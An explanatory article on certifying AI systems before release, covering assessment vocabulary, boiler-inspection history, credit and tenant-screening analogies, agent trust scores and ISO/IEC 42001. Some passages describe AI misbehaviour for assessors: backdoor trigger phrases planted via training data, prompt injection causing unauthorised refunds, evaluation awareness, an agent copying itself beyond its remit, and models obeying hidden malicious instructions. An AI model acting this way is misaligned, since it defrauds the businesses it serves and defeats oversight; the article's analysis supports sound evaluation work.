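# Certifying AI systems before release: what is tested, who tests it, and what a certificate shows

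## What it means to certify an AI system

Certification is a written statement by an outside body, made after an examination, that a named thing meets a named standard. People rely on such statements for lifts, medical devices and pressure vessels, which few people could check themselves. Certifying an AI system means making the same kind of statement about software that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications.

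Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that publish jointly. Their umbrella term is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines it, in effect, as showing that something meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification, and a maker can do some of this work alone. An assessor is any person or body that examines an AI system or its maker.

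### Origins in boiler inspection

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, traces the accident to a crack in the boiler's hull. Water ran short, the pressure rose, and the explosion killed the boiler attendant and seriously injured four men. An inspector could have found the crack, but Baden had no boiler inspections. Prussian officials had carried them out regularly since 1856.

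On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded an association in Mannheim to inspect and insure steam boilers. They modelled it on the Manchester Steam Users Association in England, which TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* describes as the world's first technical inspection association. The Mannheim association was the first of what Germans now call a TÜV (Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection association). Its successors test cars and products and, as *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) notes, certify management systems.

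Few boiler owners joined the inspection association until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all of them to join. The association could then hire its first inspector, Carl Isambert, who found design faults, wedged safety valves and staff who did not know how to run boilers safely. A year later he told the members that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. This was Isambert's assessment of his own inspections, and explosions continued elsewhere. DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* describes a deadly one at Eschweiler in 1881. Even so, other German cities copied the association within a few years, and around 1900 the German states began handing their own inspection duties to such associations.

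Early boiler inspectors each decided for themselves what made a boiler sound until the summer of 1881, when the profession agreed on binding principles for testing materials.

### The basic terms, applied to one chatbot

For example, a software firm might sell an online shop a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to 50 euros.

Testing a chatbot means determining one or more of its characteristics by a set procedure. For example, an engineer might send it 1,000 refund questions and count 970 correct answers. Deciding whether 970 is good enough is not part of the test.

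For AI researchers, an evaluation also includes interpreting the result. Here, that might mean grouping the 30 errors and concluding that the chatbot handles returns from abroad badly. Certification bodies give "evaluation" a narrower technical meaning when they certify products. ISO/IEC's drafters debated whether to use the looser word "assessment" instead in *Information technology* (2024), an early working draft of guidance on certifying AI systems.

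An audit compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. For a chatbot that handles refunds, the requirements might be that at least 95% of its refund answers are correct and that no refund exceeds the limit. The auditor then reads test records, transcripts and payment logs to see how far the chatbot meets them. Researchers disagree about what else the word "audit" implies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, reserves it for work in which independent auditors assess the risks of the whole system against an established standard or certification. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to such a standard. ISO/IEC's definition doesn't require independence, so a firm can audit itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits "audit" to examining the technology and prefers "assurance" for examining technology and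 process together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. A buyer who reads that a chatbot "has passed an audit" therefore needs to know who audited it and against what requirements.

Attestation means issuing a statement that the chatbot meets the requirements, after someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that it does. It is called declaration when the software firm issues the statement itself, and certification when an independent body issues it. ISO/IEC's draft standard *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025) explains that test results apply only to the items tested, while the final statement can cover the entire object. For the chatbot, the results apply to 1,000 questions, but the statement can cover every conversation it will ever have. The draft also notes that such a statement is not in itself a legal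 guarantee.

Accreditation is formal recognition, usually by a national body such as Germany's DAkkS, that an assessor is competent and impartial. It applies to the assessor, not the AI system, and covers only specific kinds of work. For example, accreditation to test boilers is not evidence that a laboratory can test language models.

A licence is normally a public authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. If a law barred shops from running refund chatbots until a regulator approved them, that approval would be a licence. Certification documents also use the word for a contract that lets the software firm display the certifier's mark and requires it to stop when the certificate lapses.

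### First-, second- and third-party assessment

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, a software firm checks its own chatbot. The assessment is still first-party if the firm hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the chatbot, as a shop thinking of buying it would. ISO/IEC also includes consumer groups and regulators acting to protect consumers in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the chatbot.

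In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another party's control or authority. An assessor paid by the firm it assesses can still meet that definition.

The firm knows its chatbot best and can test it every day. The shop knows what its customers ask. An outside body has less to gain if the chatbot passes, but it sees only what the firm lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this seriously limits outside assessments of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It says that most of these assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and it calls for auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Assessors who test frontier models are usually called evaluators.

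### The six parts of a scheme

A certificate is based on a scheme, the set of rules that assessors follow. ISO/IEC defines a scheme by the object it covers, its requirements and its methodology. Splitting the methodology into its main components gives six parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the certificate covers | Version 4.2, in English, connected to the shop's refund system |
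| Criteria | What the object must satisfy | At least 95% of refund answers correct; no refund above 50 euros |
| Evidence | What the assessor collects, and how | Results on 1,000 sampled questions; payment logs; records of training data |
| Assessor | Who examines, and with what qualifications | A certification body with accreditation for this work |
| Decision | Who weighs the evidence and rules on it | A reviewer who did not run the tests |
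| Later checks | What keeps the certificate valid | A retest every six months and after any change of model |

People often misunderstand what a certificate covers. Its scope statement names the version, configuration and use, so a certificate for version 4.2 in English is no evidence about version 5 in Polish. Some certificates cover an organisation's processes rather than a product. They are based on management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, which set requirements for how an organisation runs those processes. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, warns that people often mistake certificates of this type for product certificates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also distinguishes certifying a management system, which gives evidence of how a company governs its systems, from examining one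 particular system, which is a separate engagement. The chatbot firm could run its processes well and still sell a chatbot that gets refunds wrong.

Criteria have to be specific enough to check. For example, "at least 95% correct on questions drawn from last year's correspondence" is easier to certify than "helpful". ISO/IEC's draft recommends writing requirements as results, with limits and tolerances where these apply. The 2024 working draft on AI lists some 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, fairness, truthfulness and trustworthiness. It adds that a property can't be assessed unless it can be written as requirements, and would otherwise probably be dropped from the list. So the chatbot's certificate may leave out a quality the shop cares about a great deal, such as tact with an angry customer.

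When the rules on evidence let assessors choose their methods, two assessors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Prescribing every detail makes results consistent, but the scheme then fits few products and is slow to improve. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation heard of a similar tension from experts in aerospace, cybersecurity, nuclear safety and other fields. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warns of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers approve products that do not comply and buyers lose faith in compliant ones too.

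The scheme, and sometimes the law, determines who may act as assessor. For certain products, EU law requires a notified body, which is an assessor that a member state has designated.

A certificate can expire on a set date, after which the firm has to start again, or the assessor can repeat some of the work at intervals to keep the certificate valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. The scheme should also state how much the chatbot may change before it needs a new assessment. EU law sets its own threshold at "substantial modification".

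### Three meanings of integrity

People who want to certify AI systems often talk about a system's "integrity". The word covers three different things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

The oldest technical meaning of certification is that nobody has tampered with the system and it contains no hidden functions. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, expects integrity to be the main security problem of the next decade, and he counts accidental errors in data and code as integrity problems, along with deliberate changes. The basic tool for checking integrity is a checksum, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum changes. The assessor records the checksum of the chatbot it tested, and the shop compares it with the checksum of the copy on its servers. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the file.

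Neither tool shows that the original file was free of tampering. Someone might have slipped examples into the training data that teach the chatbot to grant a refund whenever a customer types a certain phrase. The checksum would still match, because the file already contained this hidden function when the assessor tested it. To find it, assessors need to examine records of where the training data came from, study the model's internals and run tests that search for trigger phrases. If the search finds nothing, there may still be a trigger phrase that nobody tried.

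Integrity can also mean that a system behaves as its maker claims and does only what its owner has authorised. Suppose a customer pastes in a message that a shop's chatbot treats as an instruction from the shop, and the customer gets an unauthorised refund of 500 euros. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Schneier counts it as an integrity attack. The checksum still matches because nobody has altered the software, but the limit on the chatbot's authority has failed. An assessor would look for that failure in hostile tests and in logs from real use, such as payment records.

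The remaining meaning concerns the developer's honesty. Schneier describes chatbots as potential "double agents". For example, one might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner. Such a chatbot can be free of tampering and work exactly as its developer intended. The assessor can find evidence in contracts, internal test results, records of decisions and interviews with staff, and compare it with the company's public claims.

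The developer's conduct is the hardest of the three to establish. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders with only public information cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Schneier still thinks the developer's conduct matters most, and he criticises laws that regulate AI systems instead of the people who control them.

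### Why a chatbot is harder to certify than a boiler

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) takes the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations, as a model and urges governments and companies to build trusted inspection bodies before the first disaster. The TÜV's history supports creating such bodies, but AI systems are very different from the equipment it was founded to inspect.

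Certifiers of AI systems have no complete specification to check against. From 1884, German engineers had guidelines for calculating boiler bodies, so an inspector could compare a design with a figure. Training a language model adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs look right on examples. Nobody writes out the rules by which the model answers, or the correct reply to every message a customer might send. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group adds that many products contain ready-made models whose developers did not have the product's use in mind, often alongside other components whose workings the assessor cannot examine.

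Behaviour also varies with the input. Two customers can ask for the same refund in different words and get different answers, and some systems give different answers to identical words. Tests can therefore only sample a system's behaviour. If the chatbot made no mistakes on 1,000 questions, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) would still allow an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 errors in 100,000 conversations. That bound holds only if the test questions resemble what customers ask, and a customer who is trying to cheat will not ask typical questions.

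Periodic inspection suits boilers because they wear out gradually, but the chatbot's firm may replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new software at any time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to come with explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

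Experts disagree about how much certification can do in the meantime. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group believes that useful schemes can start now if they make up for the gaps with process reviews, impact assessments and continued surveillance. CDEI was more cautious in 2023. In the sectors it studied, certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, after standards and assessment methods, and it doubted that voluntary AI schemes were ready to establish trust. The history of boiler inspection gives some support to both views. Isambert's inspections seem to have helped more than a decade before common test standards existed, but he could see faults such as a wedged valve, which an inspector can't do by opening a model's files, because they contain only numbers.

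ISO/IEC 42007, the international guidance on developing certification schemes for AI systems, is still a draft. Public comment closes on 3 November 2026, according to the German standards institute's notice, *Information technology* (DIN, 2026). DAkkS expects the guidance to be published in late 2027.

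## The comparison with credit checks and tenant screening

Lenders, landlords and employers often have to decide whether to trust applicants they have never met. Few can investigate them all, so they buy a report or a test from a company that specialises in assessing applicants. A shop choosing a customer-service chatbot has a similar problem.

Several writers have drawn parts of this comparison. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) points out that AI systems have no equivalent of a credit rating. Credit ratings grade securities, such as bonds, rather than people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares tracing an AI agent's actions to a responsible person with the "Know Your Customer" rules that tie financial transactions to identifiable people. AI agents are systems that can take actions through software, as a refund chatbot does. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) credits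 the phrase "Know Your Agent" to Chaffer, who used it in 2025 for an identity scheme for agents.

### How a credit check works

A credit check uses records that banks, card companies and other lenders send to credit bureaus, showing what each customer owes and whether they pay on time. A bureau's file can therefore cover most of a person's debts, while a single lender's records cover only its own loans.

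A scoring company then turns the file into a number. The US company VantageScore (2022) built its model from the records of 15 million randomly selected consumers between 2003 and 2005. The model ranks people by how likely they are to fall 90 or more days behind on a debt, and a person's score is their place in that ranking. VantageScore groups the scores into bands, typically 20 points wide, and links each band to a default rate.

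The company can then check its scores against what people later do. VantageScore follows accounts for 6, 12 and 24 months. FICO (2026), which says that 90% of top US lenders use its score, publishes results for the year after scoring. For car loans, it took borrowers' scores in April 2025 and counted the loans that went 90 or more days late by April 2026. It did the same for earlier years, back to 2008. Where the table gives a range, the rate varied across the years labelled on FICO's chart.

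| FICO Auto Score 8 | Car loans 90 or more days late within a year |
|---|---|
| 250–579 | 22.6–26% |
| 580–619 | 6.6–8.2% |
| 620–679 | 3.2–3.5% |
| 680–739 | 1.1% |
| 740–799 | 0.3% |
| 800–900 | 0.1% |

Credit cards show an even wider spread, from 55–67% of accounts in the lowest band to 0.2% in the highest.

About three in four car loans in the lowest score band did not fall 90 days behind, so the score is a poor guide to whether any one borrower in that band will repay. Lenders can still use it to set prices and limits because they lend to thousands of people, and the score is a good guide to how a large group will repay. FICO's figures also cover only people who already have loans, so they don't show whether people refused by every lender would have paid.

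The default rate at a given score can change with the economy and borrowers' habits, as VantageScore's *Score-to-Risk Relationship Remains Consistent Overall in Q3 2022* (2022) notes, so scoring companies have to keep checking it. Because missed payments are easy to count, outsiders can also compare rival scores on the same loans. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals* did this for mortgages held by Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, during the COVID-19 period. The riskiest tenth of borrowers defaulted 19.6 times as often as the safest tenth when ranked by VantageScore 4.0, and 13.9 times as often when ranked by an older FICO score. VantageScore, which hosts the report on its website, has an interest in the result, but anyone with the same loan data could repeat the calculation.

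### Tenant screening and mistaken records

Tenant-screening companies search criminal records, eviction records and credit files for an applicant's name and combine what they find. Some use software to recommend whether the landlord should accept the applicant. *AI + Tenant Screening*, a briefing from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that more than 90% of US landlords require tenant screening. That figure comes from a 2017 survey by TransUnion, which sells tenant checks.

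The most basic error is matching an applicant to somebody else's records. The Leadership Conference cites an investigation by The Markup and The New York Times that found hundreds of federal lawsuits over such mismatches. Screening companies had attached criminal histories, evictions and debts to the wrong people because their names were similar.

A record can also mislead even when it belongs to the right person. Carmen Arroyo applied for her disabled son Mikhail to move into her building so that she could care for him. The landlord turned him down after a screening product called CrimSafe flagged a criminal record. He had once been charged with theft, but the charge was dismissed and he had no convictions. Similarly, a landlord's eviction filing can stay on a tenant's report for years even if a court dismisses it.

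Other complaints concern what a report leaves out. SafeRent Solutions paid $2.275 million to settle a lawsuit by renters who alleged that its software ignored their housing vouchers, which would have paid part of the rent. One renter, Mary Louis, had a voucher, a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years and a cosigner with a high credit score, but SafeRent judged her own credit score too low.

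These cases show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. The Leadership Conference gives no measured error rate, and counting lawsuits can't produce one because the count leaves out everyone who never saw the report or never sued. Landlords who reject a good tenant don't learn of the mistake either.

*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) explains why this kind of screening tends to reject too many trustworthy people. Suppose a bad tenant costs a landlord $9,000 and turning away a good one costs $1,000. The landlord minimises expected losses by accepting only applicants who are at least 90% likely to pay. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of paying, the landlord rejects them all, including about 85 who would have paid. The landlord's calculation leaves out the harm to those 85 people. The paper adds that people who expect many cheats will take a high rejection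 rate as proof that the system works.

Certifiers of AI systems face the same trade-off, but their mistakes harm different people. A wrongly certified chatbot harms the shop and its customers. If a certifier wrongly rejects a chatbot, the harm falls on its developer and on customers who would have had better service, and nobody will collect evidence that the rejection was a mistake.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act added

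By the late 1960s, American credit bureaus influenced decisions about jobs, housing and loans, but people had little way of finding out what their files contained. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which the House passed 302 to 0. In an opinion piece, *The 1970 Law That Solves AI's Legitimacy Crisis*, business professor Andrews (2026) describes three changes the Act made that he thinks AI law should copy.

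The Act defined terms such as "consumer report" and "file", for which bureaus, courts and lawmakers had been using different words. It also imposed accuracy duties, so bureaus had to standardise their procedures and apply them consistently. People could see their files and dispute what was in them, and the bureau had to trace a disputed item to its source and correct any mistake by a deadline.

The Act did not make anyone publish a scoring formula. Andrews considers this its main strength, because a court can hold a company responsible for a wrong output without understanding how the company produced it. He cites a 2017 case in which a borrower won $2.5 million from a loan servicer. The borrower had to prove that the company failed to correct an error after repeated notice, but not that it acted with malice.

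Andrews compares AI systems to credit bureaus because the systems produce statements and decisions about people. In certification, the AI system is like the applicant and the assessor is like the bureau, so the Act's main ideas would apply to the assessor. A certification law could define what counts as a version or a failure, require assessors to follow their stated procedures, and let people challenge a finding.

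The Act relies largely on individuals to find and challenge damaging errors in their own files. A chatbot's developer would have good reason to dispute a finding that its product failed, but no reason to dispute an undeserved pass. The shop and its customers would therefore also need the right to challenge a certificate, and they would need to see the evidence behind it to use that right.

Andrews is also more optimistic about the Act than the tenant-screening cases justify. Companies were still mixing up people with similar names decades after the Act became law. The Leadership Conference reports that renters have difficulty challenging screening results, if they can challenge them at all, and that courts have struggled to apply the Act to AI tools. The right to dispute a report is also of limited use to renters who learn of an error after the flat has gone to someone else.

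### Integrity tests for job applicants

Some employers give applicants an integrity test, usually a questionnaire about honesty, attitudes to theft and past behaviour. It is meant to predict how someone will behave at work before they have any record with the employer.

Psychologists measure how well such a test predicts behaviour by its validity, which is the correlation between test scores and an outcome such as a supervisor's rating. A validity of 0 means the test is no help, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, produced very different estimates of validity.

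Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 validity coefficients, covering 576,460 data points, in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of .41, and found that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone.

Critics objected that much of the research was poor and that too much of it was unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues responded by keeping only the 104 studies that met professional standards. Test publishers and other researchers contributed similar proportions of these. They found a validity of .15 for job performance, after correcting for the unreliability of the performance measures, and .32 for counterproductive behaviour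 such as theft or absenteeism.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that goes along with the test score. For job performance, that share is about 17% using the 1993 figure and about 2% using the 2012 figure. Part of the difference could arise because employers see the performance only of people they hired, which makes tests look weaker than they are. But when Van Iddekinge and colleagues made an illustrative correction for this, the validity rose only from .15 to .18.

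Studies by test publishers reported an average validity for job performance of .27, against .12 in studies by others. Publishers may have studied more suitable jobs or left disappointing results unpublished, so the gap doesn't prove that they manipulated their data. Still, a buyer who saw only the publishers' studies would have seen an average validity more than twice as high as in the other studies.

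The way researchers measured bad behaviour made an even larger difference. Validity was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used company records and .11 when other people reported it. Someone who lies on the test may well lie again when a researcher asks about stealing. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, found correlations of .34 to .51 among students and employees. But the outcome was again what people admitted to, and all the studies collected test scores and admissions at about the same time. The studies could show that people's answers agree with each other, but not that the test predicts what someone will do next year.

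### What carries over to AI systems

The economic reason for credit reports also applies to AI systems. A small shop can't afford to test ten chatbots with 1,000 questions each. If an assessor tests them once and hundreds of shops use the results, each shop's share of the cost is small.

Sharing a report has a drawback, though, because the same person can behave differently from one debt to another. Among people FICO studied who had both a personal loan and a credit card between 2024 and 2026, 11.0% fell 90 days behind on the loan and 21.2% on the card. FICO and VantageScore deal with this by publishing separate default rates for each type of debt. A chatbot that handles refunds well could likewise be dangerous when it answers medical questions, so a general "trustworthy" label would be hard to interpret. Saparning therefore wants to authorise deployments instead of models. Each assessment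 would cover the data, permitted actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use within one jurisdiction.

Research on integrity tests applies most directly to testing AI systems before release. An integrity test records the answers applicants choose to give when they know an employer will read them, whereas a credit file records what people did when their own money was at stake. Pre-release tests of an AI system are closer to the integrity test because the system has not yet done the job. Buyers should ask whether anyone other than the test's maker has validated it, and whether the outcomes used to validate it came from records such as payment logs or from the developer's own account.

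### What does not carry over

A new AI system has almost no history. FICO calls a credit file "thin" if it has fewer than three accounts, and people "new to credit" if their accounts go back less than 36 months. About 22% of people with scores between 620 and 679 fall into one of these groups, and FICO considers them the hardest to assess. It suggests adding bank-account data on cash flow and overdrafts. For an AI system, the nearest substitute is the record of the developer's earlier products, which may have used different models.

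AI certification also lacks an outcome that everyone counts in the same way. Lenders agree on what counts as a payment 90 days late, and they report these late payments for millions of people. AI developers and their customers would have to agree on what counts as a failure, then report failures even when doing so is embarrassing.

An AI's identity is also much harder to establish than a person's. A credit bureau may confuse two people with the same name, but each is still one person with one past. Arbel and colleagues write that AIs "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". They imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one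 made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. Thick identification is meant to let the law penalise the right agent. A credit history depends on something like thick identity, because past behaviour is evidence about the future only if the same agent is still acting. To create such lasting units, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, whose every legal act would carry a digital certificate.

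A borrower's habits usually change slowly, but even a chatbot with a known owner can change overnight, and its record then describes the old product rather than the current one.

Copies of a chatbot can also fail together. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers who each independently have a 1% chance of defaulting. It should expect about 10 defaults and will almost certainly have fewer than 25. Now suppose 1,000 shops run identical copies of a chatbot that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets customers take unauthorised refunds. The expected number of affected shops is again 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. A recession can also hit many borrowers at once, but they still have different jobs and savings, while the same trick will usually work on every identical chatbot.

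Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently during the test. Job applicants also behave differently when they are being assessed, but a borrower can't build a good credit history without making years of payments.

### Trust scores for AI agents

Some developers have proposed scores for AI agents that look much like credit scores. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) describe one they developed during an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. AgentAudit records every step of an agent's work on a task, including its plan, the tools it uses and its final answer. Ten modules then give scores from 0 to 100, partly by fixed rules and partly by using a language model as a judge. The weighted average of these scores is the "Composite Trust Score".

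Nag and colleagues don't publish the individual module scores, so the example below applies AgentAudit's real default weights to invented scores for the refund chatbot.

| Module | What it checks | Weight | Invented score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | The user's request survives tampering | 0.15 | 90 | 13.5 |
| Tool correctness | Tools return true information | 0.15 | 100 | 15.0 |
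| Planner | The plan is logical | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Tool selection | The agent picks the right tools | 0.10 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Tool invocation | It gives them the right inputs | 0.10 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Alignment | Its safety reasoning is sound | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Memory | It recalls stored facts correctly | 0.08 | 90 | 7.2 |
| Tool faithfulness | Its answer matches the tools' output | 0.08 | 95 | 7.6 |
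| Security | It resists attacks | 0.08 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Execution integrity | It takes no needless steps | 0.06 | 90 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **87.7** |

An average of 87.7 would hide the chatbot's very poor security. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below, so this chatbot gets 30. If its security score rose from 25 to 30, the cap would no longer apply and the total would jump to 88.1. The cap also does not apply to low scores in the other seven modules. With security at 30, the chatbot would still get 74.6 if it scored 0 for instruction integrity, meaning that an attacker had replaced the user's request.

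Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-5's published scores were 95, 30, 90, 30, 97, 99, 91, 97 and 96, an average of 80.6. It scored at least 90 on seven tasks and hit the cap of 30 on the other two, so the average doesn't describe its performance on any of them.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 95.1, but it also scored every model's work, including its own. Nag and colleagues disclose this as a limitation. Some of their results are also odd. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on an email task with a hidden malicious instruction, even though AgentAudit classified its behaviour as "unsafe compliance", meaning that it understood the instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both received the same label on a trip-planning task that the paper describes as containing no attack.

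Nobody has fitted AgentAudit's weights to outcomes. Nag and colleagues call the weights defaults that "remain to be calibrated empirically", and justify them by reasoning about which failures do most damage to later steps. To calibrate them, researchers would have to score a large number of agents before release, count a defined kind of harm, such as unauthorised payments, over the following year, and find the weights that best separate harmful agents from harmless ones. Until then, a score of 80 can't be matched to a failure rate in the way that a credit score of 700 can be matched to a loan default rate.

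Quadri's KYA (Know Your Agents) has the same gap. It is open-source software that gives each agent a risk score based on what the agent could do. The score starts at 5 and rises with each risky feature, for example by 30 if no human oversees the agent. Dangerous combinations of features multiply the total. In one of Quadri's tests, an agent that ran program code and accepted input from users had 63 points, and a multiplier of 1.5 raised its score to 94, which moved its rating from "high" to "critical".

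KYA also keeps a trust score based on behaviour. Every agent starts at 50 out of 100, loses points for misconduct and regains them over time. Leaking data lowers the score by 10 points, and any score from 40 to 74 counts as "neutral". A new agent that leaked data once would drop to 40 and still be rated neutral, the same as an agent that has done nothing.

Quadri took the default weights for the risk score from governance literature, his company's attack tests and expert judgement. "We do not claim the defaults are optimal", he writes, and he calls calibration the most important future work. He reports that KYA detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks. This is evidence that the software detects attacks, but it doesn't show that agents with high risk scores later do more harm than agents with low ones.

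Saparning avoids averages in high-risk uses. His proposed score has five dimensions (risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability), and a system has to reach the threshold on every one. This only makes sense if a high score for risk means low risk. Under this rule, excellent planning could not make up for the refund chatbot's poor security. But a regulator would still have to choose the thresholds, and without data on outcomes it couldn't know how much more harm a threshold of 60 would prevent than one of 50.

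### A public registry of agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* would collect a history for each agent instead of prescribing a score. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to a developer guide by Singh (2026). It sets up one registry to give each agent an identity, one to store ratings from the agent's clients, and one to store the results of independent checks on its work.

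In one published version of the standard, a client can rate an agent from 0 to 100 only if the agent's owner or operator has authorised that client. The standard acknowledges that an owner can still invent clients, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For example, if ten real shops rate a chatbot at 40 and its owner adds 90 fake ones that rate it at 100, the average rises from 40 to 94. The standard leaves it to others to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

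An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation with it. The owner can also update the agent's registration file, or register a new agent if the old one's ratings are bad. The standard states that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

ERC-8004 also lacks much of the protection that the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave consumers. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, and the client who left the rating can revoke it. But the standard doesn't require anyone to investigate a disputed rating or correct a false one, and the ledger's links to supporting files are permanent.

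A registry of this kind could still help supply the outcomes that AgentAudit and KYA need for calibration. Each rating would have to identify the agent's exact version and configuration, and the client would have to report countable events, such as unauthorised refunds, as well as a number from 0 to 100.

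## Choosing what to certify and against which standard

A firm that wants a certificate has to choose whether the assessor will examine the organisation that makes the AI system, the controls that reduce one product's risks, or the finished application as customers use it. An assessor of the organisation behind the refund chatbot would check whether the firm has a procedure for approving new versions. An assessor of risk controls would check whether the firm had recognised unauthorised refunds as a risk and acted to reduce it. Only an assessor of the finished application would try to get the chatbot to pay out 500 euros.

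A certificate of one kind is often weak evidence about the other two. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* suggests that firms should ask what an assessment covers, which requirements it uses, who performs it and what others will recognise the certificate for.

### Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the chatbot's maker and the shop could hold a certificate. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements.

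Under clause 4, the chatbot firm decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. In the planning under clause 6, the firm assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them and plans an impact assessment, which considers the effects on individuals, groups and society. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and clause 8 requires the firm to carry out what it planned. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and have management review the findings. When something goes wrong, clause 10 requires the firm to correct it and remove the cause.

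By Mohandas's count, the standard's Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as having a second engineer approve each new version. The objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for people affected, use of the system, and dealings with other companies.

A firm doesn't have to adopt every control. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including some controls and excluding others. Two firms with the same certificate can therefore have different controls, and a buyer who sees only the certificate won't know which controls each firm has.

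Certification audits usually have two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the firm's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they use interviews and records to check whether staff follow the documents. According to one practitioner's study notes, *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), the statement of applicability is the main document for stage 2, and in later audits, auditors pay special attention to AI systems introduced since then.

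A certificate normally runs for three years with a surveillance audit each year, according to an anonymous online summary, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. Consistent with this pattern, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AWS named four services in the announcement: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using another AWS service would need to check whether the certificate covers it.

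### Rules for the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42006

A certificate also depends on the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify against 42001. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation bodies can use both to decide whether a certifier is competent.

In the final draft, ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. They can teach public courses using generic material and point out weaknesses during an audit. For example, an auditor could report that the chatbot firm never reviews complaints about refunds, but couldn't recommend a particular system for reviewing them.

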